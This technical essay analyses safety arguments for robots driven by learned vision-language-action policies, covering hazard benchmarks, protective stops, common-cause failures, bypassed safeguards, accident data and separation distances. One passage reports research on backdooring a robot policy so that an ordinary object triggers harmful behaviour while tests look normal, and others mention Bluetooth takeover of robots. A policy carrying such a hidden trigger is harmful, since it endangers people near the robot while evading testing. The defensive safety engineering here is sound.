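The later paper *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) raised the share of SafeLIBERO runs without a collision to 82.81% and task success to 81.62%. Its method builds the safety constraint into the process that generates the policy's actions. The safeguard is therefore part of the policy, so a safety argument that treats the policy as permanently failed can't rely on it.

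SafeLIBERO measures collisions, completed tasks and time. A robot that avoided every obstacle but spilled a cup's contents could still count as collision-free. Fan and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems by checking recordings of 24 policies on existing simulated tasks. Their eight kinds of violation include contact forces above 200 newtons, moving an uninvolved object by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a held item by more than 15 degrees, and letting it slip by more than 2 centimetres.

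Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, but each violated at least one limit in 18% to 28% of attempts. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts included a violation. One version of GR00T completed 24.8 percentage points more of the tabletop tasks than the older model OpenVLA, but stayed within all the limits in only 72.0% of attempts, compared with OpenVLA's 77.4%.

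These percentages show that a high success rate is poor evidence that a policy handles objects safely. They are not injury rates. The scenes contain no people, nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as a violation, and the benchmark does not measure heat or actual spills.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tests with simulated human hands holding objects. In the hardest of these tests, π0.5 completed 51.3% of its attempts and collided in 10.0%, so almost 39% failed without a collision. In some of the collision-free failures across the benchmark, the robot had a firm, stable grasp of the wrong object. In a warehouse, this mistake usually leads to a wrong delivery, but confusing two similar bottles of chemicals could poison someone.

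### Harm through the meaning of an action

Some actions are dangerous only because of what the objects are. Pouring one liquid into another takes the same movement whether the mixture is harmless or gives off a toxic gas. If a harmless action and a harmful one produce identical positions, speeds, forces and separations, a safety function that measures only these quantities cannot tell them apart, so it can prevent the harmful one only by also blocking the harmless one.

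In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from pairs of tasks that need the same skill in a similar scene, but only one of which is safe. For example, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a stove in the dangerous one. They trained four vision-language-action models on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, one of the models, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones, and it came to the brink of completing the dangerous ones in 61% of attempts.

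A repeat of the test used π0 on a real robot arm, with harmless substitutes for dangerous materials and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. Each condition had 100 trials. The test also included a version trained on examples in which the robot breaks off a dangerous task and returns to its starting position.

| Task | Safe version completed | Dangerous version completed | Dangerous version after refusal training |
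|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |

Refusal training worked well on these tasks and barely changed the average success rate on the safe ones. In simulation, most remaining failures involved pairs whose scenes and instructions looked almost alike. That is a weakness for industrial use, where a policy could easily confuse two similar containers but is unlikely to be ordered to make toxic gas.

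Recognising a dangerous request is hard for a model even when it doesn't have to move a robot. Cui and colleagues showed two models a scene and an instruction and asked whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56% of the openly malicious instructions and 36% of those with a subtle trap.

### What the assumption predicts for an uncovered hazard

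Under the permanently-failed assumption, a hazard that no safety function responds to causes harm at every exposure. Suppose the picking robot handles items heavy enough to injure someone, and its only protection is the scanner and the protective stop. The analyst must assume the policy throws an item at the person on each of the 9,000 entries a year. For hazards that the stop does cover, the calculated ceiling was about 1.1 × 10⁻³ hazardous events a year, about eight million times lower.

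A more reliable scanner would not reduce the figure of 9,000 thrown items a year, because the calculation does not include the scanner's failure rate. Even if the stop works every time, it cannot stop an item the robot has already thrown. Nobody would expect a real policy to throw that many items, but the figure correctly reflects that nothing in the safety argument prevents it from doing so.

For delayed harm, the analyst has to count the policy's opportunities to cause it, not the number of entries. If the policy could combine two chemicals on any pick, every pick is an opportunity. At 500 picks an hour, that is three million a year, most of them with nobody near the robot.

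The assumption reveals a gap only if the hazard is on the list of dangerous failure modes that IEC 61508 requires.

### Ways to deal with an uncovered hazard

The most reliable remedy is to restrict the tools, objects and tasks so that the hazard cannot arise. Something other than the policy has to enforce the restriction. For example, the supply line can be set up so that it never delivers knives to the bin. Training the policy never to pick up knives would not be enough, because the safety argument would then rely on the policy. If only one cleaning product is within the arm's reach at a time, the robot cannot mix two of them, whatever the policy does. Limits on the mass and length of items also keep the stopping and contact tests valid. However, companies buy learned policies to handle variety, and each restriction reduces that variety. Few such restrictions would be practical in a home.

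Guards also work without any claim about the policy. A solid screen can stop a thrown item if it withstands an impact from the heaviest item at the highest possible speed, which is 25 joules for 2 kilograms at 5 metres per second. A screen does not stop fumes or protect anyone who has gone through the gate. An interlock can stop the arm before the gate opens, but a hot casting or a badly stacked pile will still be a hazard.

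Another option is to add a safety function, if a sensor can reliably measure some sign of the hazard. A certified speed limit bounds how far the robot can throw an object. Universal Robots' tool-tilt limit, with a tolerance of 3 degrees, could keep an open container upright as long as the container doesn't slip in the gripper. A load sensor could detect an overweight item. Each added function has its own failure rate and needs its own validation.

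Safety functions can rarely detect harm that depends on what the objects around the robot are, so researchers use AI models to recognise it. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) uses a large language model to identify unsafe arrangements, such as liquids above electronics, and a barrier function to make the robot avoid them. The barrier function can enforce only the rules that the language model produces. If the language model fails to identify a danger, the robot's movements can satisfy every constraint and still cause harm.

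Chen and colleagues measured how often an AI judge misses such dangers by having a vision-language model check each task and hold the robot still if the task seemed unsafe. The model caught every electrical and fire hazard but only 73% of chemical hazards, and none of the cases where the robot would damage or throw away someone's property. On average it missed 23%, while even SIL 1 allows at most 10%. It also raised false alarms in a third of the safe fire-related tasks. Li and colleagues warn that a correct decision can come too late to prevent harm.

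When none of these remedies is enough, the developer can make a limited claim about the policy, for example that it almost never throws anything. The safety argument then relies on the policy for that hazard alone and still treats it as failed for all the others. Even at the lowest rate that a developer can claim for an uncertified controller under IEC 61508, about one throw in 150,000 entries, the picking robot would throw 0.06 items a year, more than 50 times the ceiling for hazards that the stop covers. That rate might be tolerable for light cartons that would only bruise someone, but probably not for steel castings.

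Such a claim needs evidence specific to the hazard, and current test results are far from the required rate. Even after refusal training, π0 completed 0.4% of the dangerous tasks on the real robot. Those trials began with a dangerous instruction, so attempts might be far less frequent in a working cell, but the developer would have to show how frequent they are.

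## Can the policy disable the safety function, or one cause defeat both?

Even a well-designed protective stop gives no protection while it is disabled. Suppose a power surge makes the picking robot's learned policy swing the arm at random. The swinging doesn't affect the safety argument, which already assumes a dangerous command at every entry. The surge matters only if it also disables the protective stop.

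If the safety argument takes no credit for the policy, the analyst doesn't have to estimate how often one cause defeats both the policy and the stop. The analyst needs only the stop's failure rate, but that rate has to include every cause of failure. A PFH from a data sheet covers random faults in the parts, but not a carton in front of the scanner or a technician who has switched it off.

The stop can lose its effect in four ways: the robot may damage or block it; it may share a faulty part or wrong setting with the policy; an outside condition or an attacker may weaken it; or people may bypass it.

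### Damage and obstruction by the robot

The policy's most dangerous command may be one that drives the arm into the scanner, because a scanner knocked out of position may keep reporting an empty floor. If the arm tears the scanner's cable instead, the robot should stop, since designers normally treat a lost signal as a reason to stop.

The robot can also hide a person from the scanner by putting a carton between them. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, so it cannot detect anyone behind the carton. If the carton is inside the monitored area, the scanner reacts to it as it would to a person and stops the arm. But integrators may leave a zone out of the monitored area so that the arm does not keep stopping itself, and a carton there blocks the scanner's view without triggering a stop. A carton of width w at distance r from the scanner hides a strip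 of width wR/r at distance R. If the arm holds a 40-centimetre carton in the scanner's line of sight one metre away, the hidden strip is 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 3 metres, wide enough for someone to approach undetected.

NVIDIA's page *Robotics Safety* describes a safety concept for an autonomous forklift. External cameras monitor the inside of a trailer and the docking area, and the system raises an alert when something blocks their view. For a no-credit argument, a blocked view would have to stop the robot, because an alert alone does not protect anyone.

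Integrators can mount the scanner out of the arm's reach, even when the arm is holding its longest item, or use certified position limits to keep the arm away from it. A thrown item may still hit the scanner, so it may also need a sturdy housing. Some scanners can also detect that they have moved by checking the position of a fixed reference, such as a wall.

Wear is a slower form of damage. ISO 13849-1 estimates the mean time to dangerous failure of a mechanical switch as

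**MTTF_D = B/(0.1n)**

Here n is the number of operations per year, and B is the number of operations after which 10% of such switches have failed dangerously. Suppose B is one million and every stop operates the switches that cut the arm's power. With 9,000 stops a year, the mean time to dangerous failure is about 1,100 years. If the policy also exceeds a speed limit once a minute, stops rise to 369,000 a year and the mean time falls to 27 years.

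The number of entries barely affected the hazard rate calculated earlier because that calculation used a fixed failure rate. For parts that wear out, the failure rate depends on the policy, so the safety controller can count stops and keep the robot switched off once the switches are due for replacement.

### Shared power, clocks and settings

A safety controller in its own housing may still share a power supply, a clock or a settings file with the policy's computer.

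For a fixed arm, a complete loss of power is usually harmless because the brakes engage. An overvoltage is more dangerous, since it can damage both channels of a two-channel stop and leave their outputs switched on.

A shared clock can weaken safety checks whether it runs fast or slow. If it runs 10% fast, the safety controller overestimates the time between two position readings and so underestimates the arm's speed, and a limit of 1 metre per second lets the arm move at 1.1 metres per second. If the clock runs 10% slow, a one-second timeout lasts 1.11 seconds, and a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second gets an extra 18 centimetres closer before it expires. Real clocks are far more accurate than this unless they are faulty, but a controller can detect such a fault only by comparing the clock with a second one.

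A wrong setting can affect both the policy and the safety controller without any component failing. Suppose an engineer enters 5 kilograms as the heaviest load in a file that both use, but the bin contains items of 8 kilograms. The policy may swing heavy items too fast, and the safety controller will underestimate the stopping distance. Correcting the value only for the policy would make the robot behave better but would not repair the safety argument.

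### The beta-factor model for a two-channel stop

In a two-channel stop, the second channel helps much less if one cause can disable both. The usual way to estimate this effect is the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) explain in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. The model splits each channel's failure rate λ into a part from independent causes, (1 − β)λ, and a part from shared causes, βλ.

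Suppose each channel of the picking robot's stop has hidden dangerous failures at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a test after T = 6,000 hours finds them.

1. The probability that a given channel fails independently before the test is about (1 − β)λT.
2. The probability that both channels do so is the square of this. Dividing by T gives an average rate of (1 − β)²λ²T.
3. Shared causes disable both channels together at a rate of βλ.
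4. The failure rate of the whole stop is the sum:

**PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ**

Every entry places a demand on the stop, so nearly every failure of the whole stop leads to a hazardous event. A stop with a single channel would result in 6 × 10⁻³ such events a year.

| β | Independent failures per hour | Shared failures per hour | Hazardous events a year | Improvement on one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
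| 0 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 167-fold |
| 2% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 39-fold |
| 5% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 18-fold |
| 10% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.5-fold |
| 15% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5-fold |

At a β of 5%, shared causes account for nine-tenths of the stop's failures. The total failure rate is within the band for SIL 3, but at a β of 10% it falls into the band for SIL 2. More frequent checks would not help much. If the safety controller compared the two channels at every entry, it would find a single failed channel within about 40 minutes and almost eliminate the independent failures, but the shared-cause failures would remain. In this model, a third identical channel does not reduce them either.

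The result therefore depends mostly on β, which is hard to know. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 lists values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors and valves.

Hauge and colleagues found higher values in practice when they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Among the main equipment groups, they counted 795 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, and 211 of these belonged to events with a shared cause. They suggested β values between 11% and 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For gas and fire detectors, the closest equivalents to a robot's sensors, the value rose from 7% to 15%. Factory scanners may work in milder conditions than gas detectors, and the installations differed widely, but an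 analyst who uses 2% for a robot cell should still justify that choice.

The model suits random hardware failures better than design errors. IEC 61508-6 describes it as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". The model takes a fraction, β, of the rate at which working parts fail over time, and a design error has no such rate. Two identical channels with the same design error fail together whenever a situation triggers it, so β for that error is 1. How often such situations arise depends partly on the policy. Field data can include some design errors, as Hauge and colleagues' data did, but only those that have already caused a recorded failure.

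The prototype in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Two identical computer chips process camera images separately, and either can stop the robot if a person comes too close. If one chip crashes, the other can still stop the robot while the first restarts. The design aims for PL d and assumes that only one fault occurs at a time.

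However, if both chips run the same detection network, both will miss any person the network fails to recognise. The minimum distance could also be wrong on both chips. During design, a large language model reads the safety standard and helps derive a formula and values for speed, delay and braking distance, which engineers must verify. If they miss a wrong value, both chips will use it. The second chip protects against one chip crashing, but the safety argument needs other evidence that the network and the formula are right.

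### AI and safety logic on one chip

Some manufacturers now run a learned policy and the safety logic on the same chip. This saves space and wiring in mobile robots, but it makes it harder to show that the two are independent. An analysis that treats the policy as failed must also assume that the policy's software may fill the shared memory, block a data connection or run the processors at full power until the chip overheats.

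NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a prominent example, has a "safety island" on its chip, a separate group of processors with its own memory, power rail and clocks. There is also a safety microcontroller on the circuit board that carries the main computing module. A February 2026 NVIDIA product brief shows arrangements in which the island and the microcontroller run safety functions while other processors on the chip control the machine. Agility's humanoid robot Digit uses the platform to help manage the safety zone around itself.

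NVIDIA claims "true hardware separation" between safety and other functions in one technical article, but its product brief describes the island as "maximally independent" of the rest of the chip. The second wording is easier to defend because both parts share a piece of silicon, a package and a cooling system, so a crack or severe overheating could affect both. The platform monitors temperature, voltage and clocks to detect such problems. If the whole chip failed, the external microcontroller could still order a stop, provided the designer gives it a way to do so that bypasses the chip.

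The claimed safety levels also apply to different things. For random hardware failures, NVIDIA describes the chip as "compatible up to" SIL 2 and the island as compatible up to SIL 3. For the development process, it claims compatibility up to SIL 3. QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* advertises an operating system for the same platform that is "pre-certified" up to SIL 3 and isolates programs so that a fault in one cannot spread to safety-critical ones. This isolation does not raise the hardware's limit, so a safety function that relies on a SIL 2 part of the chip cannot reach SIL 3 just by running on a SIL 3 operating system.

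Public evidence of outside assessment covers less than these claims do. The product brief lists an inspection report from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, but does not give its findings. TÜV Rheinland also inspected the forklift concept, which is narrower than certifying a finished vehicle. NVIDIA refers customers to third-party documents for the configuration and scope that each assessment covers.

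NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory for its customers. According to the accreditation document from the US body ANAB (2025), the laboratory reviews documentation for conformity with NVIDIA's own application note, which draws on IEC 61508 and other standards. Customers can then take the laboratory's report to a certification body. The inspection may catch mistakes in how a customer uses the chip, but it does not independently test whether a runaway policy can disturb the safety island.

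A robot builder who wants to treat the policy as failed on such a chip therefore needs the assessor's report for the exact configuration, and should check that the report covers interference from the AI processors. The picking robot's builder can skip most of this work because its safety controller is separate, but still needs to check the shared power supply and settings.

### Outside conditions and cyberattacks

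The hazard-rate formula treats failures of the stop as independent of people's entries, but an outside condition can cause both. Suppose a bag bursts in the picking cell 12 times a year, and each time the dust blinds the scanner for three minutes. The scanner is then blind for 36 minutes a year, or 0.01% of the operating time, so about 0.9 of the 9,000 annual entries would happen during those minutes by chance. But people may also enter because a bag has burst. If someone does so every time while the scanner is blind, there are 12 unprotected entries a year.

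Safety scanners normally stop the robot when dirt covers their window, so this case should be rare. The analyst has to look for conditions that weaken detection without triggering such a stop, and ask whether the same conditions bring people into the cell.

An attacker can choose when to attack. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains that an intrusion can create hazards, make existing hazards more frequent, or prevent safety functions from working. Treating the policy as failed already allows for more frequent hazards, and for new ones if they lie inside the envelope, but it does not protect against an attack on the safety function.

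*The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a Robot Report article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes attacks that illustrate this difference. In one, researchers manipulated a policy so that an ordinary object, such as a coffee mug, triggered harmful behaviour. The attack worked 97% of the time, and the policy performed normally when the object was absent. Tests could easily miss such a flaw, but a no-credit argument would still hold, because it already assumes the policy behaves as badly as a sabotaged one could.

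Researchers also found that attackers could take full control of the onboard computer in certain four-legged and humanoid robots over Bluetooth, and that an infected robot could then attack others nearby. The safety argument still holds if the onboard computer cannot change the safety settings or disable the safety controller. If it can, the same attack can defeat both the policy and the safety function. Hardware failures usually affect one cell at a time, but an attack could disable the stops in 1,000 cells on the same day, and no PFH includes that possibility.

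The current edition of IEC 61508 recommends a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis identifies an attack as reasonably foreseeable, but it requires no specific protective measures. For process plants, IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment and controlled access to the safety system. According to the chapter on the two standards, neither is sufficient against the weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House recorded at nuclear power plants in 2015. These included unchanged default passwords, infected software updates and staff charging their phones from control-room computers. In 1992, a contractor's infected computer passed malware to a plant through a secure remote connection.

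The contractor's case is relevant to robots whose policies need regular retraining. If a technician uses one laptop to install a new policy and to adjust the scanner's monitored area, malware on that laptop can reach both the policy and the scanner. Separate laptops would help, as would a physical key the technician must turn before changing any safety setting. The safety controller may also need to send the policy's computer the reason for a stop. It can use a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that no data can travel back.

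### Bypassed safeguards

People sometimes disable a safeguard because it slows their work. The best recent figures come from *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, for which the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, 17.2% for certain tasks only and 10% permanently. In woodworking and metalworking, the average estimate was 39.6%.

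These are estimates from people who chose to answer, and they concern machines in general, not only robots. A 2006 DGUV report estimated from the views of about 1,000 experts that bypassing affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Researchers also examined about 200 machines for that study. Most respondents in the newer survey thought that bypassing had become less common over the previous decade, but the two surveys differ too much to measure the decline.

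How often people bypass a safeguard depends heavily on its type. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors. Only 14.9% reported this for protective devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. This is encouraging for a cell with a laser scanner, but if someone shrinks the scanner's monitored area in software, a supervisor has no wedged door or missing fence to notice.

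Even rare bypassing of the stop would cause most of the picking robot's hazardous events. If people switched off the stop for 0.1% of the operating time, or six hours a year, about nine entries a year would be unprotected. Under the permanently-failed assumption, each of these would be a hazardous event, and the total would be more than 8,000 times the ceiling of 1.1 × 10⁻³ a year from hardware failures. To keep bypassing below that ceiling, the stop could be disabled for no more than about one entry in eight million.

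Nobody could verify such a low rate by inspection. Analysts usually leave bypassing out of the hazard rate and deal with it through design and supervision, but the hazard rate then applies only to cells where nobody has bypassed the stop. Where somebody has, the rate of hazardous events is proportional to the rate of dangerous commands from the policy, as it is when the scanner's field has a gap. Careful training is therefore worthwhile even when the safety argument does not rely on it.

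The policy can also influence how often people bypass the stop. Survey respondents most often said that people bypass safeguards to troubleshoot and clear faults (63.3%), followed by setting up machines (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). A clumsy policy that jams the bin creates more troubleshooting and fault clearance. Frequent stops also reduce output, which gives managers a reason to tolerate bypassing. Just over half of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypassing. In companies that tolerated it, 33% of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Resulting accidents were reported by 36.8% of respondents in companies that tolerated bypassing and 17.9% in the others. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news item on the survey, gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from bypassed safeguards.

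Designers can remove some of the incentive to bypass safeguards. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* recommends special operating modes and devices that let the machine move only while a worker holds a control. These let a technician watch a slow movement up close without disabling anything. Respondents to the German survey most often favoured "intelligent safeguards" (72.4%), including cameras that distinguish people from machinery. Such a camera system would probably rely on machine learning, so the safety function would again have the problem that the no-credit argument keeps out of it. A simpler check for the picking cell would be to require someone to walk into the monitored area at the start of each shift and to keep the robot switched off until the scanner detects them.

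### What accident studies show about safeguards

None of the larger studies of robot accidents counts how often people were hurt while the safeguards were working, but they give some information about what people were doing when they were hurt.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in a national register of fatal work injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents in Korea. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined the largest set, 1,076 injury claims, most of them minor.

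| Study | Activity at the time | Information about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Layne: 41 deaths | Maintenance in 24 cases | A robot cell, cage or curtain mentioned in about a quarter of cases, but no count of whether it was working |
| Lee and colleagues: 369 accidents | Operation 46%, maintenance 43%, installation or preparation 11% | No count |
| Suresh and colleagues: 1,076 claims | No count of maintenance | Robot caged in 13.9% of claims, uncaged in 31.2%, unknown in 54.8% |

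The figures for maintenance probably understate the share of accidents during unusual work. Most of the Korean accidents "in operation" happened during irregular jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. Of the 17 US deaths for which the records described the maintenance, 12 involved clearing jams, cleaning sensors or troubleshooting. A controller in perfect working order could have caused at least two of these deaths. In one, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power and the robot arm struck him. In the other, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again.

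Controller faults seem to account for a minority of the Korean accidents. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the 369 to unsafe behaviour, most often access to a dangerous place. Their categories for maloperation and for breakdowns or faulty repairs contain 61 cases, or 17%, and include human errors as well as malfunctions. But the label "unsafe behaviour" is debatable, because a person can reach a dangerous place only if the safeguards allow it.

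The Ohio data also include many injuries that no controller or protective stop could have prevented. The robot had no power in 18.8% of claims, and about a fifth of all claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as from lifting robot parts. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), a smaller study of 77 severe US accidents, found that finger amputations were among the main injuries from stationary robots. It calls for guards and sensors that can detect individual hands and feet. A scanner that monitors the floor for legs may not detect a hand reaching over the bin.

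Dangerous commands may matter more than the accident records suggest. Working safeguards prevent accidents, so the records mostly contain cases in which protection was missing or inadequate. The studies also do not report how many hours people spent near robots, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk per entry. Most of the robots ran conventional programs with predictable movements, and a learned policy might cause more accidents by moving unexpectedly.

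The records do support treating maintenance as a separate case in the safety argument. A person who clears a jam may be closer to the arm than the scanner's field allows for, and may have suspended the protective stop to get there. The simplest protection is to lock the power off. If the technician needs the arm to move, the safety controller can block all commands from the learned policy and let the arm move only slowly, while the technician holds down an enabling switch. Both measures work even if the policy has permanently failed, but only if people use them, so clearing a jam safely has to be nearly as quick as reaching in without them.

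## How much productivity does the assumption cost?

The picking robot loses about 2% of its output to protective stops, which happen whenever someone comes near, and a busier cell could lose more than 20%. Most of this loss isn't due to machine learning, because a hand-written program behind the same scanner would stop just as often. Distrusting the policy reduces output further only where the integrator could have relied on knowing a hand-written program's path, speed and loads.

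### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring has to stop the robot before an approaching person can reach it. The safety function must therefore react when the two are still this far apart:

**S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C**

Here v_h is the person's speed toward the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed toward the person. T_r is the time the safety function takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand reaching past the sensor's boundary before detection, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

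The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work near people. ISO merged that specification into ISO 10218-2 in 2025, moving the distance formulas to Annex L and making them binding, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

The table applies the formula to an arm at two speeds, with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and allowances of 0.3 metres.

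| | Arm at 1.5 m/s | Arm at 0.75 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Distance the person walks | 0.80 m | 0.48 m |
| Distance the arm moves before braking | 0.15 m | 0.075 m |
| Braking distance | 0.30 m | 0.075 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Separation distance | 1.55 m | 0.93 m |

Halving the arm's speed shortens the required separation distance by 40%. At full speed, the person's walking accounts for just over half of the distance. If the safety function could verify that the person was standing still, the arm could run at 1.5 metres per second with only 0.75 metres of separation.

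Engineers can also solve the formula for the highest speed allowed at a given distance. If the arm brakes with constant deceleration a, the limit is

**v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h**

The arm in the table brakes at 3.75 m/s². When the person is 1 metre away, the arm may approach at up to 0.84 m/s, or 56% of its full speed. At 0.46 metres or less, it must not approach.

These distances grow when the robot is in poor condition. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a robot moving at 1 metre per second normally needs 1.90 metres, but needs about 2.86 metres with weaker braking, a slower reaction and less certain sensing. Heavy loads, heat, wear and dirt on the sensor can all cause these changes. An integrator who uses a fixed field has to set it for the worst conditions that will occur in the cell, so when the robot is in good condition it stops for people almost a metre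 further away than it needs to.

### Time lost to protective stops

The share of time lost is the number of entries per hour times the seconds lost at each, divided by 3,600. If each entry stops the picking robot for 40 seconds and there are 1.5 entries an hour, the robot loses 60 seconds an hour, or 1.7% of its output. Over a year that is 100 hours, or 50,000 picks at 500 an hour.

With 20 entries an hour, the loss is 800 seconds, or 22% of the hour. It would be closer to 20% if people arrived at random, because some would arrive while the arm was already stopped.

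Lost productivity depends as much on how the robot restarts as on the number of entries. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, someone has to clear the light curtain and acknowledge the stop on an operator panel before work resumes. A scanner that monitors the whole area can confirm that it is empty, so the arm may be able to restart automatically. If that cut each stop to 10 seconds, 20 entries an hour would take up only 5.6% of working time. A light curtain alone isn't enough for automatic restart, because it detects a person crossing the boundary but not one standing inside.

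Many cells also use an intermediate zone. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a scheme in which the robot works at full speed while people are far away, slows down when they are nearer, and stops when they are close. For the arm in the table, the stop zone at half speed extends to 0.93 metres. The slow zone has to begin at about 1.8 metres, because the person and the arm can come 0.86 metres closer together while the arm is slowing down.

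Suppose 15 of the 20 people only walk through the slow zone, the other five enter the stop zone, and each person stays for 40 seconds. The arm then works at half speed for 600 seconds and stands still for 200. If output is proportional to speed, the loss is 500 seconds an hour, or 14% instead of 22%. Certified functions can enforce both the speed limit and the stop, so the scheme requires no trust in the policy.

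### Measurements of fixed and moving zones

The best evidence for learned controllers comes from *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), in which a two-armed robot inserted and soldered cables on a working motor production line in a South Korean factory. The robot had no fence around it, but a laser sensor and a neural network detected people, and the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed or stopped when they came near.

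The robot completed 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, and 322 of its 324 insertion and soldering operations succeeded. Its average cycle took 159 seconds without safety pauses, compared with 141 seconds for experienced workers.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much longer production takes under each of three safety rules than if the robot never slowed or stopped for people. For the first and last rules, they replayed sensor recordings from the production of ten motors.

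| Safety rule | Extra production time |
|---|---|
| Slow zone and stop zone, with a neural network detecting people | 9% |
| Stop zones around each part of the arm that grow with its speed | 11% |
| Immediate stop when anything comes within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

The production run supports the first figure. It averaged 172 seconds per motor over 108 motors, 8% more than the cycle without pauses.

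A no-credit argument could not use the rule that lost the least productivity as it stands, because the neural network that detects people is an uncertified research prototype. A certified scanner with a fixed field would probably perform more like the last rule. Kim and colleagues did not test a fenced version of the cell. A fence would have kept passers-by from stopping the robot, but the worker who loaded and unloaded parts every 12 to 15 minutes would have had to open a gate each time.

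The productivity lost to the stops was also small compared with the gain from automation. While the robot soldered, the worker could run another machine and test finished motors. Kim and colleagues estimate that this raised the output of that production stage by 81% to 99%.

Choosing a better fixed field can recover some output without changing the robot's controller. With a smaller field, fewer passers-by trigger a stop, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size therefore depends on how many people walk past, which the integrator rarely knows when the cell is built.

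Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, measured this traffic with cameras in two working factory cells. Their software replays the recorded paths of people against every field size that satisfies the separation formula and counts the stops that each would have caused. It then recommends the size with the lowest total cost:

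**cost = c_s × (stop rate) + c_p × (1 − v/v_nom)**

Here c_s is the production time lost at each stop, c_p is the penalty for running slowly, v is the speed the field permits and v_nom is the robot's normal speed. In one cell, the recommended field shrank from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Two cells are too few for a general estimate, and Bajrami and colleagues present the figure as indicative.

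Zones that move with the robot save more time. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues in which such zones cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static zone, and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. Those tests assumed near-perfect knowledge of the person's position, which a factory camera cannot provide when people are partly hidden.

### The 2026 control-barrier-function results

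The standard speed limit assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed, which lowers productivity if someone is nearby most of the time. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tried to reduce this loss. Their barrier function uses the person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the robot and the person would get if the robot braked now. The controller may choose only movements that keep this predicted distance above a minimum.

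Two controllers of this kind were compared with the standard limit in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds. All three performed the same pick-and-place task with the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Path points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit, fixed path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, limited deviation from the path | 789 | 92.9% |

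The standard limit held the robot to an average of 15% of its planned speed. The fastest controller avoided the person by swerving, so it missed more than a third of its path points and sometimes moved into the person's workspace. Limiting how far the robot could deviate from its path solved most of this problem and still gave 19 times as many laps as the standard limit. The ratio would be much smaller in a cell like the picking robot's, where nobody is nearby for most of the hour.

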